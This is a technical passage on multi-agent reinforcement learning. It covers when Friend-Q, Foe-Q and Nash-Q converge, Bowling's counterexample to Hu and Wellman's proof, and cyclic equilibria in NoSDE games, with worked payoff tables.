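Every common-payoff game has a coordination equilibrium, and every two-player zero-sum game has an adversarial one. Other games can also have these equilibria, but Shoham and colleagues find it hard to think of natural examples.

### What the values mean in other games

In every game, an agent that plays the learned Foe-Q strategy from state s gets an expected discounted reward of at least V(s), whatever the others do. In each state, the strategy ensures that the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state is at least the value of the current state. Applying this inequality t times shows that the expected discounted rewards from the first t steps, plus γ^t times the expected value of the state reached, total at least V(s). The last term vanishes as t grows, so the rewards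 alone total at least V(s). Shoham and colleagues count this in favour of minimax strategies over Nash strategies, because an agent has a reason to play a minimax strategy even if it knows nothing about what the others will do.

This guarantee holds only for the policy learned at convergence. Before then, the Q-table can overestimate the payoff the agent can secure, as in the bridge example with entries at 10.

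The Friend value is only an upper bound, and the agent has no protection if the others don't do what its plan requires.

Outside Littman's two classes, the agents' separate plans may not be compatible. The game in which two friends choose between the concert and the match is an example for both algorithms. Under Friend-Q, each friend goes to their own favourite and both get 0, failing in the same way as the two drivers at the bridge.

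Under Foe-Q, each agent maximises its worst-case payoff by going to its less preferred event with probability 2/3. This gives each an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever the other does. Foe-Q therefore learns the same values as the game's randomised Nash equilibrium, but the policies it learns are not an equilibrium. Agent 2 goes to the concert with probability 2/3, so agent 1 could raise its expected payoff to 4/3 by always going there.

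Similar limits apply to other operators. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, proved that certain variants of correlated-Q converge to stationary correlated equilibrium policies, but only in zero-sum and common-interest games. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) uses a different kind of equilibrium. Its agents are risk-averse, and its operator has a unique fixed point, a risk-averse equilibrium of the stochastic game, to which the Q-values converge under the usual learning-rate conditions. However, the update in that result applies the exact operator to the whole table at every step, so it is closer to Shapley's procedure than to learning from samples.

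### Ties between joint actions

Even where Littman's second theorem applies, correct values may not be enough to play the equilibrium. Melo and Ribeiro give an example with three agents who share one payoff and each choose a, b or c. They earn 10 if all three choose the same action, 5 if all three choose different ones, and −20 otherwise. Friend-Q learns these payoffs exactly and correctly values the game at 10. But three joint actions are worth 10, and the table doesn't show which one the other agents will choose. If each agent chooses an action uniformly at random, they all match with probability 1/9, all differ with probability 2/9, and earn about −11 on average.

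A shared tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first tied joint action in alphabetical order, solves the problem when all the agents hold the same table. They can do so in a common-payoff game because they see the same rewards and joint actions. In a general-sum game, their rewards differ, and so do their estimation errors. For example, agent 1 may estimate 10.01 for (a, a, a) and 9.99 for (b, b, b), while agent 2 estimates the reverse. More experience shrinks these gaps, but even a tiny gap determines which joint action looks best.

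Friend-Q agents can also miss a unique coordination equilibrium. Suppose that Left-Left gives both agents a reward of 2, Right-Right gives 2 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, and a mismatch gives neither anything. Left-Left is the only joint action that is best for both. Agent 2 goes left, but Left-Left and Right-Right tie in agent 1's table, and agent 1 has no record of agent 2's payoffs to break the tie, so it may go right. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this case by studying only no-conflict games, in which the agents agree on which outcomes are best. It notes that in one-shot no-conflict games, tabular Friend-Q is certain to reach the Pareto-optimal equilibrium (one where no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another) if there is only one. It may not if there are several, or in more complex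 environments.

Foe-Q has a milder version of the problem. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Up-Left is an adversarial equilibrium, and agent 1's Foe value is 1. Agent 2 always gets 0, so all its strategies are equally safe and it may well choose Right. Agent 1 then gets 2 from Up but would get 3 from Down, so the agents are not in equilibrium. Still, neither agent gets less than its Foe value, whereas Friend-Q agents can lose their whole payoff if they break a tie differently.

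Shoham and colleagues object that agents with several optimal equilibria need an oracle to coordinate their choices, and that this undermines the case for using learning to coordinate at all. The objection is weaker if one designer controls all the agents, since the designer can build in a convention for choosing an equilibrium. Agents with different owners have to find a convention through play.

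In 2002, Wang and Sandholm presented the first algorithm that converges with probability 1 to an optimal equilibrium in any common-payoff stochastic game. Melo and Ribeiro combined its coordination method, biased adaptive play, with Q-learning. In each state, the agents treat every optimal joint action as worth 1 and all others as worth 0, so the outcomes worth 5 in the three-agent example no longer attract them. Each agent then draws a random sample of K from the last m joint actions played in that state. If the sample contains an optimal joint action, and the other agents' choices throughout the sample fit a single optimal joint action, the agent plays its part in the most recent optimal one. Otherwise it plays a best reply to the frequencies of the others' actions in the sample and breaks ties at random. With n agents, they are certain to coordinate in the long run if m ≥ K(n + 2). Chance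 eventually produces a run of matching choices, and the agents then have no reason to change their actions.

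## The conditions under which Nash Q-learning converges

Friend-Q and Foe-Q converge because their value operators never enlarge an error in the Q-values. The Nash payoff can enlarge one enormously, even in a game with a single decision. Agent 2 runs a gate on agent 1's road, and agent 1 has nothing to decide:

| Gate | Open | Shut |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 10, 1 | 0, 0.99 |

Agent 2 slightly prefers Open, so Open is the only equilibrium and agent 1's Nash payoff is 10. If agent 2's payoff from Shut rises by 0.02 to 1.01, Shut becomes the only equilibrium and agent 1's Nash payoff drops to 0. Agent 1's value therefore changes by 10, whereas a non-expansion would change it by at most 0.02.

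The changed entry belongs to agent 2. An agent's maximum and minimax value depend only on its own table, but its Nash payoff also depends on the other agents' preferences, which a tiny change in their tables can reverse. A rule for choosing among equilibria doesn't help, because each version of the gate has only one equilibrium. Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, note that the Q-functions of stochastic games have no easily identifiable contraction operator outside special cases such as zero-sum, symmetric and cooperative games.

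### Hu and Wellman's assumption and lemma

Hu and Wellman therefore restricted the stage games in their 1998 proof. They assumed that every stage game the agents meet during learning, and every stage game of the limit Q*, has a Nash equilibrium of one of two types, a global optimum or a saddle point. Littman's coordination and adversarial equilibria are the same two ideas under later names. If u_i(σ₁, σ₂) is agent i's expected payoff when the two agents play σ₁ and σ₂, the conditions are:

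- For a global optimum, u_i(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u_i(ρ₁, ρ₂) for both agents and all strategies ρ₁ and ρ₂.
- For a saddle point, (σ₁, σ₂) is an equilibrium, u₁(σ₁, ρ₂) ≥ u₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every ρ₂, and u₂(ρ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₂(σ₁, σ₂) for every ρ₁.

For more than two agents, *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) defines a saddle point so that no agent is worse off even if all the others deviate together.

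A game has a global optimum exactly when one cell contains every agent's highest payoff, because an expected payoff never exceeds the best entry in an agent's table. The two robots' game has one at Left-Left. Matching pennies has a saddle point, in which both agents toss a fair coin. The narrow bridge has neither. No cell gives both drivers 7, and in each of its three equilibria, a deviation by one driver could lower the other's payoff. In the mixed equilibrium, for example, each driver expects 14/3, but this falls to 4/3 if the other always goes.

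The proof rests on a lemma about a single round of updating. Let P_t be the map that replaces Q-values with the update target r_i + γV_i(s′), using the reward and next state observed at step t. The lemma states that

‖P_t Q − P_t Q*‖ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q*‖

where the double bars denote the largest difference between corresponding entries. The rewards cancel, so the lemma holds if the Nash payoff of the estimated stage game is never further from the true Nash payoff than the largest error in the tables. Given the lemma, convergence follows as it does for Friend-Q and Foe-Q, under the same conditions on exploration and learning rates.

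### One value for each type

A game can have several global optima or several saddle points, but each agent's value is the same at all equilibria of the same type. For global optima, this is because each one gives every agent the highest payoff in its table.

For saddle points, let (σ₁, σ₂) and (τ₁, τ₂) be two of them in the same game. Then

u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(τ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(τ₁, τ₂)

The first step holds because agent 1 can't gain by deviating from an equilibrium. The second holds because, when agent 1 plays its part in the second saddle point, its payoff can't fall if agent 2 deviates to σ₂. The first saddle point is therefore worth at least as much to agent 1 as the second. Swapping the two saddle points gives the reverse inequality, so they are worth the same to agent 1. The same argument applies to agent 2.

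The middle term must equal the other two, so agents that pick different saddle points still get the same payoffs. Agents that pick different global optima may get different payoffs, as in Melo and Ribeiro's three-agent game, but such ties affect only how the agents play, not their Q-values.

By these equalities, a Nash-Q agent that always updates with a global optimum uses the largest entry in each agent's table, as Friend-Q does. An agent that always updates with a saddle point uses the minimax value, as Foe-Q does. Both operators are non-expansions, so either rule supports convergence if the agents use it throughout, but the 1998 assumption allowed them to switch between the two.

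### Bowling's counterexample

Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the lemma fails under the original assumption. The counterexample is a game with three states. From s0, where both agents get 0 and their actions have no effect, play moves to s1. There the agents play a one-shot game and collect its payoffs, and play moves to s2, where nothing more happens. The payoffs at s1 depend on a small number ε. With ε = 0.1 they are:

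| True game at s1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0.8, 1.1 |
| Down | 1.1, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9 |

The game has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. Agent 1 does better with Down and agent 2 with Right, whatever the other does, so Down-Right is the only equilibrium. It gives each agent 0.9, whereas Up-Left would give each 1. Down-Right is a saddle point because each agent gets 1.1 if only the other deviates. With γ = 0.9, the true value at s0 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

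Now let the agents' estimates for s1 be:

| Estimated game at s1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.1, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
| Down | 1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Every entry is off by exactly 0.1. In this game, Up and Left are the better actions whatever the other agent does, so Up-Left is the only equilibrium. It is also a global optimum, worth 1.1 to each agent. The estimate at s0 is 0.9, which is off by 0.09. Both stage games at s1 satisfy the 1998 assumption.

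One round of updating sets the value at s0 to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. This is 0.18 from the true value of 0.81, twice the distance before the update, while the lemma's bound is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In general, the error after the update is 2γε, which exceeds the lemma's bound of γε for every positive γ and exceeds the original error ε whenever γ is above one half.

The factor of 2 arises because the agents overestimate Up-Left by 0.1 and Up-Left's true value is 0.1 higher than that of the equilibrium they should have used. The second difference can be much larger, and in the gate game it is 10.

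Bowling's example disproves the lemma and so invalidates the proof, but Nash-Q still converges in this game. No payoffs follow s1, so its entries are running averages of the true payoffs and converge to them whatever the agents do elsewhere. Once every error at s1 is below 0.05, Down-Right is also the only equilibrium of the estimated game, and the value at s0 then converges to 0.81. An inflated value causes larger errors in games with loops, where it can feed back into the estimates for the state that produced it.

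### The case the proof missed

Let û₁ be agent 1's estimated payoffs and u₁ its true payoffs, and suppose no entry is off by more than D. The estimated game has the equilibrium (σ̂₁, σ̂₂) and the true game has (σ₁, σ₂). The gap appears when we try to show that the estimated value exceeds the true one by at most D.

If the true equilibrium is a global optimum, two steps are enough:

û₁(σ̂₁, σ̂₂) ≤ u₁(σ̂₁, σ̂₂) + D ≤ u₁(σ₁, σ₂) + D

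The first allows for the error in the table, and the second holds because no strategies give agent 1 more than a global optimum does.

If the estimated equilibrium is a saddle point, an extra step is needed:

û₁(σ̂₁, σ̂₂) ≤ û₁(σ̂₁, σ₂) ≤ u₁(σ̂₁, σ₂) + D ≤ u₁(σ₁, σ₂) + D

Agent 1 doesn't lose when agent 2 deviates from the estimated saddle point, the error adds at most D, and agent 1 can't gain by leaving the true equilibrium.

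Neither argument works if the true equilibrium is a saddle point but not a global optimum, and the estimated one is a global optimum but not a saddle point. The counterexample has this combination, which Bowling identified as the case missing from Hu and Wellman's proof. The chain breaks because both agents' actions differ between the two equilibria. Starting from Down-Right, both agents gain by switching together, though neither gains by switching alone.

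The bound on how far the estimated value can lie below the true value uses the same arguments with the two games exchanged, so it can fail when the true game has only a global optimum and the estimated game has only a saddle point. This happens in the gate example if agent 2's true payoff for Shut is 0.99 and the estimate is 1.01. In the true game, Open gives both agents their highest payoff. In the estimated game, Shut is a saddle point, because agent 1 has no way to deviate and would be better off if agent 2 did. An agent who overestimates that one entry by 0.02 therefore undervalues the state by 10.

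### The repaired theorem

Bowling's repair requires the equilibria of all the estimated and true stage games to be of one type, either all global optima or all saddle points. The upper and lower bounds then hold, and so does the lemma.

Hu and Wellman adopted a condition of this kind in the 2003 journal version and also specified which equilibrium the agents use. As *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) restates it, one of two conditions must hold:

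- Every stage game, at every time and in every state, has a global optimum, and the agents update their Q-values with their payoffs in it.
- Every stage game, at every time and in every state, has a saddle point, and the agents update their Q-values with their payoffs in it.

If one of these holds, the agents keep trying every joint action in every state, and the learning rates meet the usual conditions, Nash-Q's values converge with probability 1 to the Q-values of a Nash equilibrium of the stochastic game.

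The clause about updating matters because one game can have both types:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Up-Left is a global optimum worth 2. Down-Right is a saddle point worth 1, since both agents still get 1 if either switches alone. Bowling's version refers to "the Nash equilibrium" of each stage game, as if there were only one. If the agents used Up-Left after one step and Down-Right after the next, the state's value would change from 2 to 1 with no change in their tables.

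If this game is the only state and the agents play it forever with γ = 0.9, the state's value to each agent is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 when they always play the global optimum and 10 when they always play the saddle point. Both are stationary equilibria, so the payoffs alone don't determine which value a Nash-Q agent should learn.

The designer must therefore choose the type of equilibrium in advance, much as a designer using Friend-or-Foe Q-learning must label the other agents as friends or foes. A rule such as "use a global optimum whenever there is one" isn't enough, because a stage game may have a global optimum only through estimation error, as Bowling's estimated game does.

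The journal's condition doesn't cover the limit separately, but if the tables converge, their limit has the same type of equilibrium. Suppose every table has a cell that is best for all agents. Because there are finitely many cells, some cell must be best for all agents infinitely often, so it is also best for all of them in the limit. A similar argument works for saddle points.

The condition is stricter than convergence requires, because the non-expansion argument compares the estimated and true games one state at a time. Agents could therefore use global optima in some states and saddle points in others, as long as each state keeps the same type throughout. A game in which two agents cooperate to reach a room and then compete inside it could satisfy this weaker condition.

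Other papers use the same proof for related algorithms. *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019) adapts Nash Q-learning to agents that care about risk as well as average reward. Its proof also begins by showing that equilibria of the same type have equal values, and concludes that the map from Q-values to Nash values is non-expansive. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) uses inequalities like the ones above to show that when an algorithm's estimates can only decrease, the stage games' values can only decrease too.

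### Tables that appear along the way

The repaired theorem is correct, but its condition is hard to use because it applies to every table the agents produce during learning. Those tables depend on the agents' starting values, their learning rates and the order in which they try their joint actions.

The true game in Bowling's example has a saddle point, yet ordinary learning can leave the permitted class after two trials. Let both agents start with zeros everywhere and use learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so that the first trial of a joint action replaces its entry completely. After one trial each of Up-Left and Up-Right, the stage game at s1 is:

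| Estimate after two trials | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0.8, 1.1 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 prefers Up in both columns, and agent 2 then prefers Right, so Up-Right is the only equilibrium. It isn't a global optimum, because agent 1 would get a higher payoff of 1 at Up-Left. It isn't a saddle point either, because agent 2's payoff would drop from 1.1 to 0 if agent 1 switched to Down. Once the agents try the two remaining joint actions, the table becomes exact and the saddle point returns, but the theorem's condition has already failed.

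Bowling raised this problem against the original assumption and found that the revised assumption makes it worse. A table that satisfies the condition may be followed by one that doesn't, and every table must also be of the same type as Q*, which the agents are still trying to learn. Bowling concluded that these limitations rule out a real guarantee of convergence. Shoham and colleagues call it "extremely unlikely" that a game will satisfy the condition and say that it is hard to verify at the outset whether it does. Medhin and colleagues also describe the conditions as difficult to ensure.

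A designer can ensure these stage-game conditions in two classes of game. In a common-payoff game, a Nash-Q agent that starts all its tables with the same values and updates them with the same learning rates keeps the tables identical. The highest entry is then best for everyone, so every stage game has a global optimum. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can start one table as the negative of the other, and the updates preserve that relationship. Every stage game is then zero-sum and has a saddle point. Even in these games, the conditions can fail if the tables start without these relationships.

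### Whether many games qualify

Shoham and colleagues find the convergence results "quite awkward" because Nash-Q was meant for general-sum games, but the theorem covers cases much like the zero-sum and common-payoff games that earlier algorithms already handled. Their doubt about natural examples outside those two classes applies here too. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) describe the games in which Nash-Q and Friend-or-Foe Q-learning converge to an equilibrium as a slight generalisation of the two classes.

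The criticism is overstated for one-shot games, because some that are neither zero-sum nor common-payoff have a saddle point or a global optimum. The equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, probably the best-known game in game theory, is a saddle point. The stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone, has a global optimum if a share of the stag is worth more than a hare.

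The charge is more convincing for games with many states. Every state's stage game must qualify when its payoffs include the value of future play, and in the hallway with two doors, future rewards can set the agents against each other even though no immediate reward does. If the true stage games all have global optima, the policies that play them give every agent its highest possible return from every state, so the stochastic game has a coordination equilibrium. If they all have saddle points, the game has an adversarial equilibrium. The repaired theorem therefore applies only to games in which Friend-Q or Foe-Q would learn the same values from any starting table.

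Assuming that the equilibrium is a global optimum or a saddle point, *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* shows that agents that act greedily on their Q-values receive the Nash payoffs, and argues that Nash-Q's equilibrium calculation is unnecessary.

Shoham and colleagues also question the use of Nash equilibrium, both in the algorithm and as the test of its success. They ask why the equilibrium of each stage game should matter when the agents are playing a longer game. Fink's equilibrium condition justifies using stage-game equilibria at the limit, but not before it, when the values may not correspond to any policies the agents could follow. Even at the limit, the result covers only stationary policies, so it excludes equilibria in which an agent rewards or punishes others for their earlier actions.

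What counts as success depends on the aim, and Shoham and colleagues' 2006 article distinguishes five that researchers often confuse. One is to compute a property of the game, such as an equilibrium, and a convergence theorem is directly relevant to it. Another is to control a team of agents from a single design. These agents can't deviate from the algorithm, so stability against deviation matters little compared with the team's total payoff. A third is to earn a high reward against the opponents an agent is likely to meet. Shoham and colleagues do not regard convergence to equilibrium as a goal in itself for this aim, and Nash-Q's theorem is uninformative about it unless the opponents also play their parts in the equilibrium.

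### Convergence without the condition

Hu and Wellman reply that the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In experiments with two grid games that both violated it, learning always converged in one and sometimes failed to converge in the other.

A partial explanation is that, close to Q*, the Nash operator can behave like a non-expansion even when the equilibrium is neither a global optimum nor a saddle point. Suppose that each true stage game has only one equilibrium, in which every agent plays a single action and would strictly lose by switching alone. If the errors in the tables are small enough, the estimated game has the same equilibrium and no other. Each agent's Nash payoff is then its own entry for that joint action, so the error in the value is no larger than the error in the entry.

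How close the tables have to be depends on how strongly the agents prefer their equilibrium actions. In Bowling's true game, each agent prefers its action by 0.1, so errors below 0.05 are harmless. In the gate game, agent 2 prefers Open by only 0.01, so errors must stay below 0.005. This argument does not show that learning will get the tables that close. That depends on what happens while the errors are larger, when one wrong preference can shift a value by any amount.

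Bowling's list of general-sum games in which learning is easier is consistent with this. It includes fully collaborative games, some games with several equilibria, and games that Bowling calls solvable by iterated dominance. In games of this last kind, repeatedly deleting actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the other agents do leaves each agent with one action. If the deleted actions are worse by a clear margin, small errors don't change which actions remain.

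In 1998, Hu and Wellman had already described the algorithm as useful when the game has a unique Nash equilibrium, and advised combining it with other learning techniques when there are several. Uniqueness prevents agents from updating with different equilibria of the same table, but it does not rule out a jump, since the gate game has a unique equilibrium on each side of its jump.

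## Games in which learned Q-values do not yield an equilibrium

In the gate game, a small error in the Q-values can distort the Nash payoff during learning. In some other games, an agent cannot find the equilibrium from its Q-values even when they are exact. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005), using games with only two states.

### A turn-taking game

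In their example, only one agent has a choice in each state. Agent 1 moves in state 1 and can keep, which leaves play there, or send, which takes it to state 2. Agent 2 has the same options in state 2, where sending takes play back to state 1. The discount factor is 3/4, and the rewards are:

| State and action | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, agent 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
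| State 1, agent 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, agent 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, agent 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always keeps on its own turn earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4. The larger rewards of 3 depend on the other agent. This makes every pair of deterministic stationary policies unstable:

- If agent 1 sends, agent 2 prefers to send, because each return to state 1 earns it another 3. Sending is worth 36/7, or about 5.1, and keeping is worth 4.
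- If agent 2 sends, agent 1 prefers to keep, because passing play back and forth earns it nothing.
- If agent 1 keeps, agent 2 prefers to keep, because sending would leave it in state 1 with no further reward.
- If agent 2 keeps, agent 1 prefers to send, because it then collects 3 at every later step. Sending is worth 9.

Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty"), because they have no stationary deterministic equilibrium.

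Fink's theorem still guarantees a stationary equilibrium, so it must involve randomising. Let agent 1 send with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. An agent randomises only if both actions are worth the same to it, so agent 1's value in state 1 is the 4 it gets from always keeping. Sending is worth ¾V₁(2), which gives V₁(2) = 16/3. In state 2, agent 1 gets 3 + ¾ × 16/3 = 7 if agent 2 keeps and ¾ × 4 = 3 if agent 2 sends. Therefore

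7(1 − q) + 3q = 16/3, so q = 5/12.

By the same reasoning, V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. In state 1, agent 2 gets 3 + ¾ × 4 = 6 if agent 1 sends and ¾ × 16/3 = 4 if agent 1 keeps. Therefore

6p + 4(1 − p) = 16/3, so p = 2/3.

There is no other stationary equilibrium. If either agent played deterministically, the other's best reply would be deterministic too, and none of the four deterministic pairs is an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium.

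They found it surprising that these games need randomisation, because each agent knows the state and only one agent moves at a time. In matching pennies, an agent randomises to hide its choice from an opponent who moves simultaneously.

### Different policies with the same Q-values

The equilibrium Q-values of the turn-taking game are:

| State and action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, agent 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
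| State 1, agent 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, agent 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, agent 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

In both states, the agent that moves is indifferent between its actions. Agent 1 has to send with probability 2/3 to make agent 2 indifferent, but agent 1's own two Q-values are equal whatever probability it uses. Every sending probability p is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at state 1, with payoffs to agent 2 ranging from 4 to 6, and only a payoff of 16/3 is consistent with the rest of the Q-table.

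An algorithm that solves stage games cannot pick out that equilibrium. If it chooses the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, agent 1 sends and agent 2 keeps, so V₂(1) becomes 6 and V₁(2) becomes 7. The next update raises agent 1's entry for sending from 4 to 5.25, so the algorithm moves away from the correct table even though it started there.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every NoSDE game there is another NoSDE game with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy and different state values. In this example, raising agent 1's reward for sending from 0 to 1/4, and its reward when agent 2 keeps from 3 to 13/4, produces such a game. Agent 2 then sends with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12, and V₁(2) falls from 16/3 to 5, but all eight Q-values stay the same.

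The state values contain the missing information. If agent 2 knows that V₁(2) = 16/3 and that agent 1's entries in state 2 are 7 and 3, it can solve for q = 5/12. Zinkevich and colleagues suggested storing state values as well as Q-values as a possible solution, but knew of no algorithm that did so.

### What the update rules do in this game

Their other negative results concern value iteration, which updates every Q-value at once using the true rewards and transitions. In each round, an equilibrium-selection rule picks an equilibrium of every stage game, and its payoffs become the new state values. The rule can be any function that picks a Nash or correlated equilibrium, so the results apply to the operators used in Nash-Q and correlated-Q.

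Starting from zero, the moving agents' Q-values develop as follows:

| Round | Agent 1 keeps | Agent 1 sends | Agent 2 keeps | Agent 2 sends | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | keep, keep |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0 | send, keep |
| 3 | 2.69 | 3.94 | 2.31 | 2.81 | send, send |
| 4 | 3.95 | 1.27 | 3.11 | 3.23 | keep, send |
| 5 | 3.96 | 2.21 | 3.43 | 2.43 | keep, keep |
| 6 | 3.97 | 3.91 | 3.57 | 1.82 | keep, keep |
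| 7 | 3.98 | 5.18 | 3.68 | 1.36 | send, keep |

From round 2 on, the choices repeat every five rounds. The moving agent is never indifferent, so every selection rule makes the same choices and none reaches the equilibrium values. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that the rule maximising total payoffs fails in every NoSDE game, from any starting values.

Each Nash-Q update changes one entry and moves it only part of the way toward its target, so these results do not show that its Q-values fail to converge in this game. Even if they converged to the equilibrium values, the agents would still face the ties in the table of equilibrium Q-values.

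Littman proved that Friend-Q and Foe-Q updates converge, but in this game they converge to policies that are not an equilibrium. Under Friend-Q, agent 1 sends because it assumes agent 2 will keep forever, which would be worth 9 to agent 1. Agent 2 sends because it assumes agent 1 will send every time. Both therefore always send, and agent 1 earns nothing, although it could get 4 by keeping. Under Foe-Q, both agents always keep, and agent 1 gets 4 from state 1, although sending would give it 9.

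### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues proposed interpreting value iteration's output differently, as a cyclic policy. This is a finite list of stationary policies π₁, …, π_k that the agents follow in order, one per step, and then repeat. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating at any stage of the cycle, given that play continues with the next policy on the list. A stationary equilibrium is the special case k = 1.

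Each round of value iteration computes the agents' best choices assuming that they play the previous round's policies next, so the agents have to play the rounds in reverse order. In the turn-taking game, the cycle begins with both agents keeping for two steps. Agent 1 then keeps while agent 2 sends, then both send, and finally agent 1 sends while agent 2 keeps. In the limit of value iteration, agent 1's value in state 1 varies between about 5.2 and 6.8 over the cycle, and agent 2's value in state 2 varies between about 4.3 and 4.7. Both values stay above 4, each agent's value in the stationary equilibrium.

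For NoSDE games, Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration with the total-payoff rule finds an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many rounds. For other games, their guarantee is approximate. If the values after the last round differ by at most ε from those k rounds earlier, no agent can gain more than εγ/(1 − γ^k) by deviating from the corresponding cycle. Because values are bounded, the values from some two rounds must eventually be close, but the theorem gives no bound on how long that takes or how long the cycle is.

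The cycle can be very long. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in a talk with the same title as the 2005 paper, gave an example in which two agents, A and B, take turns choosing whether to quit or send. If A quits, the game ends with payoffs of 1 to A and −2 to B. If B quits, the payoffs are 2 to A and −1 to B. Both agents would rather B quit than A, but B would prefer the game never to end. A therefore sends if B is about to quit, and B quits only if A would otherwise quit. The cyclic equilibrium has 4 policies at γ = 2/3, 8 at γ = 0.9 and 693,149 at γ = 0.999999.

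Agents playing a cyclic equilibrium also need a shared clock and must store a policy for each stage of the cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues imagine a referee who keeps time. Their method also needs the rewards and transitions in advance, so it is a planning method, and a Nash-Q agent can't use it to find the cycle from experience.

*Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997) had already described a three-person game whose only equilibria are cyclic and in which no stationary policies come close to an equilibrium. Fink's theorem guarantees that finite discounted games have a stationary equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be hard to find, and cyclic equilibria are an alternative.

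### How often value iteration fails

To test whether the turn-taking game is a rare exception, Zinkevich and colleagues ran value iteration on random games. Each reward was a random whole number from 0 to 99, each joint action led to one randomly chosen next state, and γ was 0.75. After 1,000 rounds, they counted a run as converged if the last two sets of values differed by at most 0.0001, and as cyclic if the values repeated with a period of at most 100 rounds.

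The first batch consisted of turn-taking games with 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions, 1,000 games for each combination. In 48% of the games where value iteration did not settle on a single policy, no deterministic stationary equilibrium existed. These made up as much as 5% of all games. In the rest, one existed but value iteration did not find it. Value iteration converged to a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of games.

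In the second batch of games, both agents chose simultaneously in every state, and each had two or three actions. The authors compared eight rules: Friend, Foe, the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and five correlated-equilibrium rules. The rules reached a stationary equilibrium in a smaller share of games as the number of states grew. In 26% of the games with 10 states and 3 actions, none of the eight rules reached one. That figure comes from 100 games, so the true share could plausibly be from about 18% to 35%. The rule that selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff reached a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of games.

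The high success rate for cycles may depend on the discount factor. In the quitting game, a discount factor of 0.999 would produce a cycle of around 700 policies, but the tests only allowed cycles of up to 100. Independent random rewards also produce few games with the structure of a real problem, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often a designer would encounter a failure.

### Learning from the history of Q-values

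An algorithm can avoid the ambiguity if it doesn't compute its policy from the latest Q-values alone. In *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019) gave every state its own no-regret learner, an algorithm whose average payoff falls short of that of the best fixed action in hindsight by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. Each learner receives new Q-values every round and bases its action probabilities on the whole sequence.

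With all six no-regret algorithms tested on the turn-taking game, the average Q-values approached the equilibrium ones, but the average policies differed between algorithms, which is possible because the same Q-values are consistent with more than one policy. Agent 1 sent with probability 2/3 under only two of the algorithms. These were a new variant of regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to how much the agent regrets not having played them, and optimistic multiplicative weights, which gives extra weight to the most recent payoffs. In the theory for one-shot games, the latest payoff is counted twice. That was not enough to reach 2/3 in this game, but counting it four or more times was.

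Kash and colleagues do not prove convergence for games with several agents and several states. In these runs each agent also had access to the other's current policy, which Nash-Q does not require.

### Agreeing on an equilibrium

The turn-taking game has only one stationary equilibrium. If a game has several, the agents' Q-values can converge and still be inconsistent with one another. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this version of the stag hunt:

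| Stag hunt | Hare | Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Stag | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

Both agents hunting hare is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting stag. Suppose both agents run Nash-Q and play this game forever with γ = 0.9, and agent 1 always updates with the stag equilibrium while agent 2 always updates with the hare equilibrium. Future play adds the same amount to every payoff in a table, so neither agent has a reason to switch equilibria. Agent 1's tables converge to a value of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 for each agent, and agent 2's tables to 30. Agent 1 then hunts stag alone and earns 0 at every step, although it could earn 3 by hunting hare.

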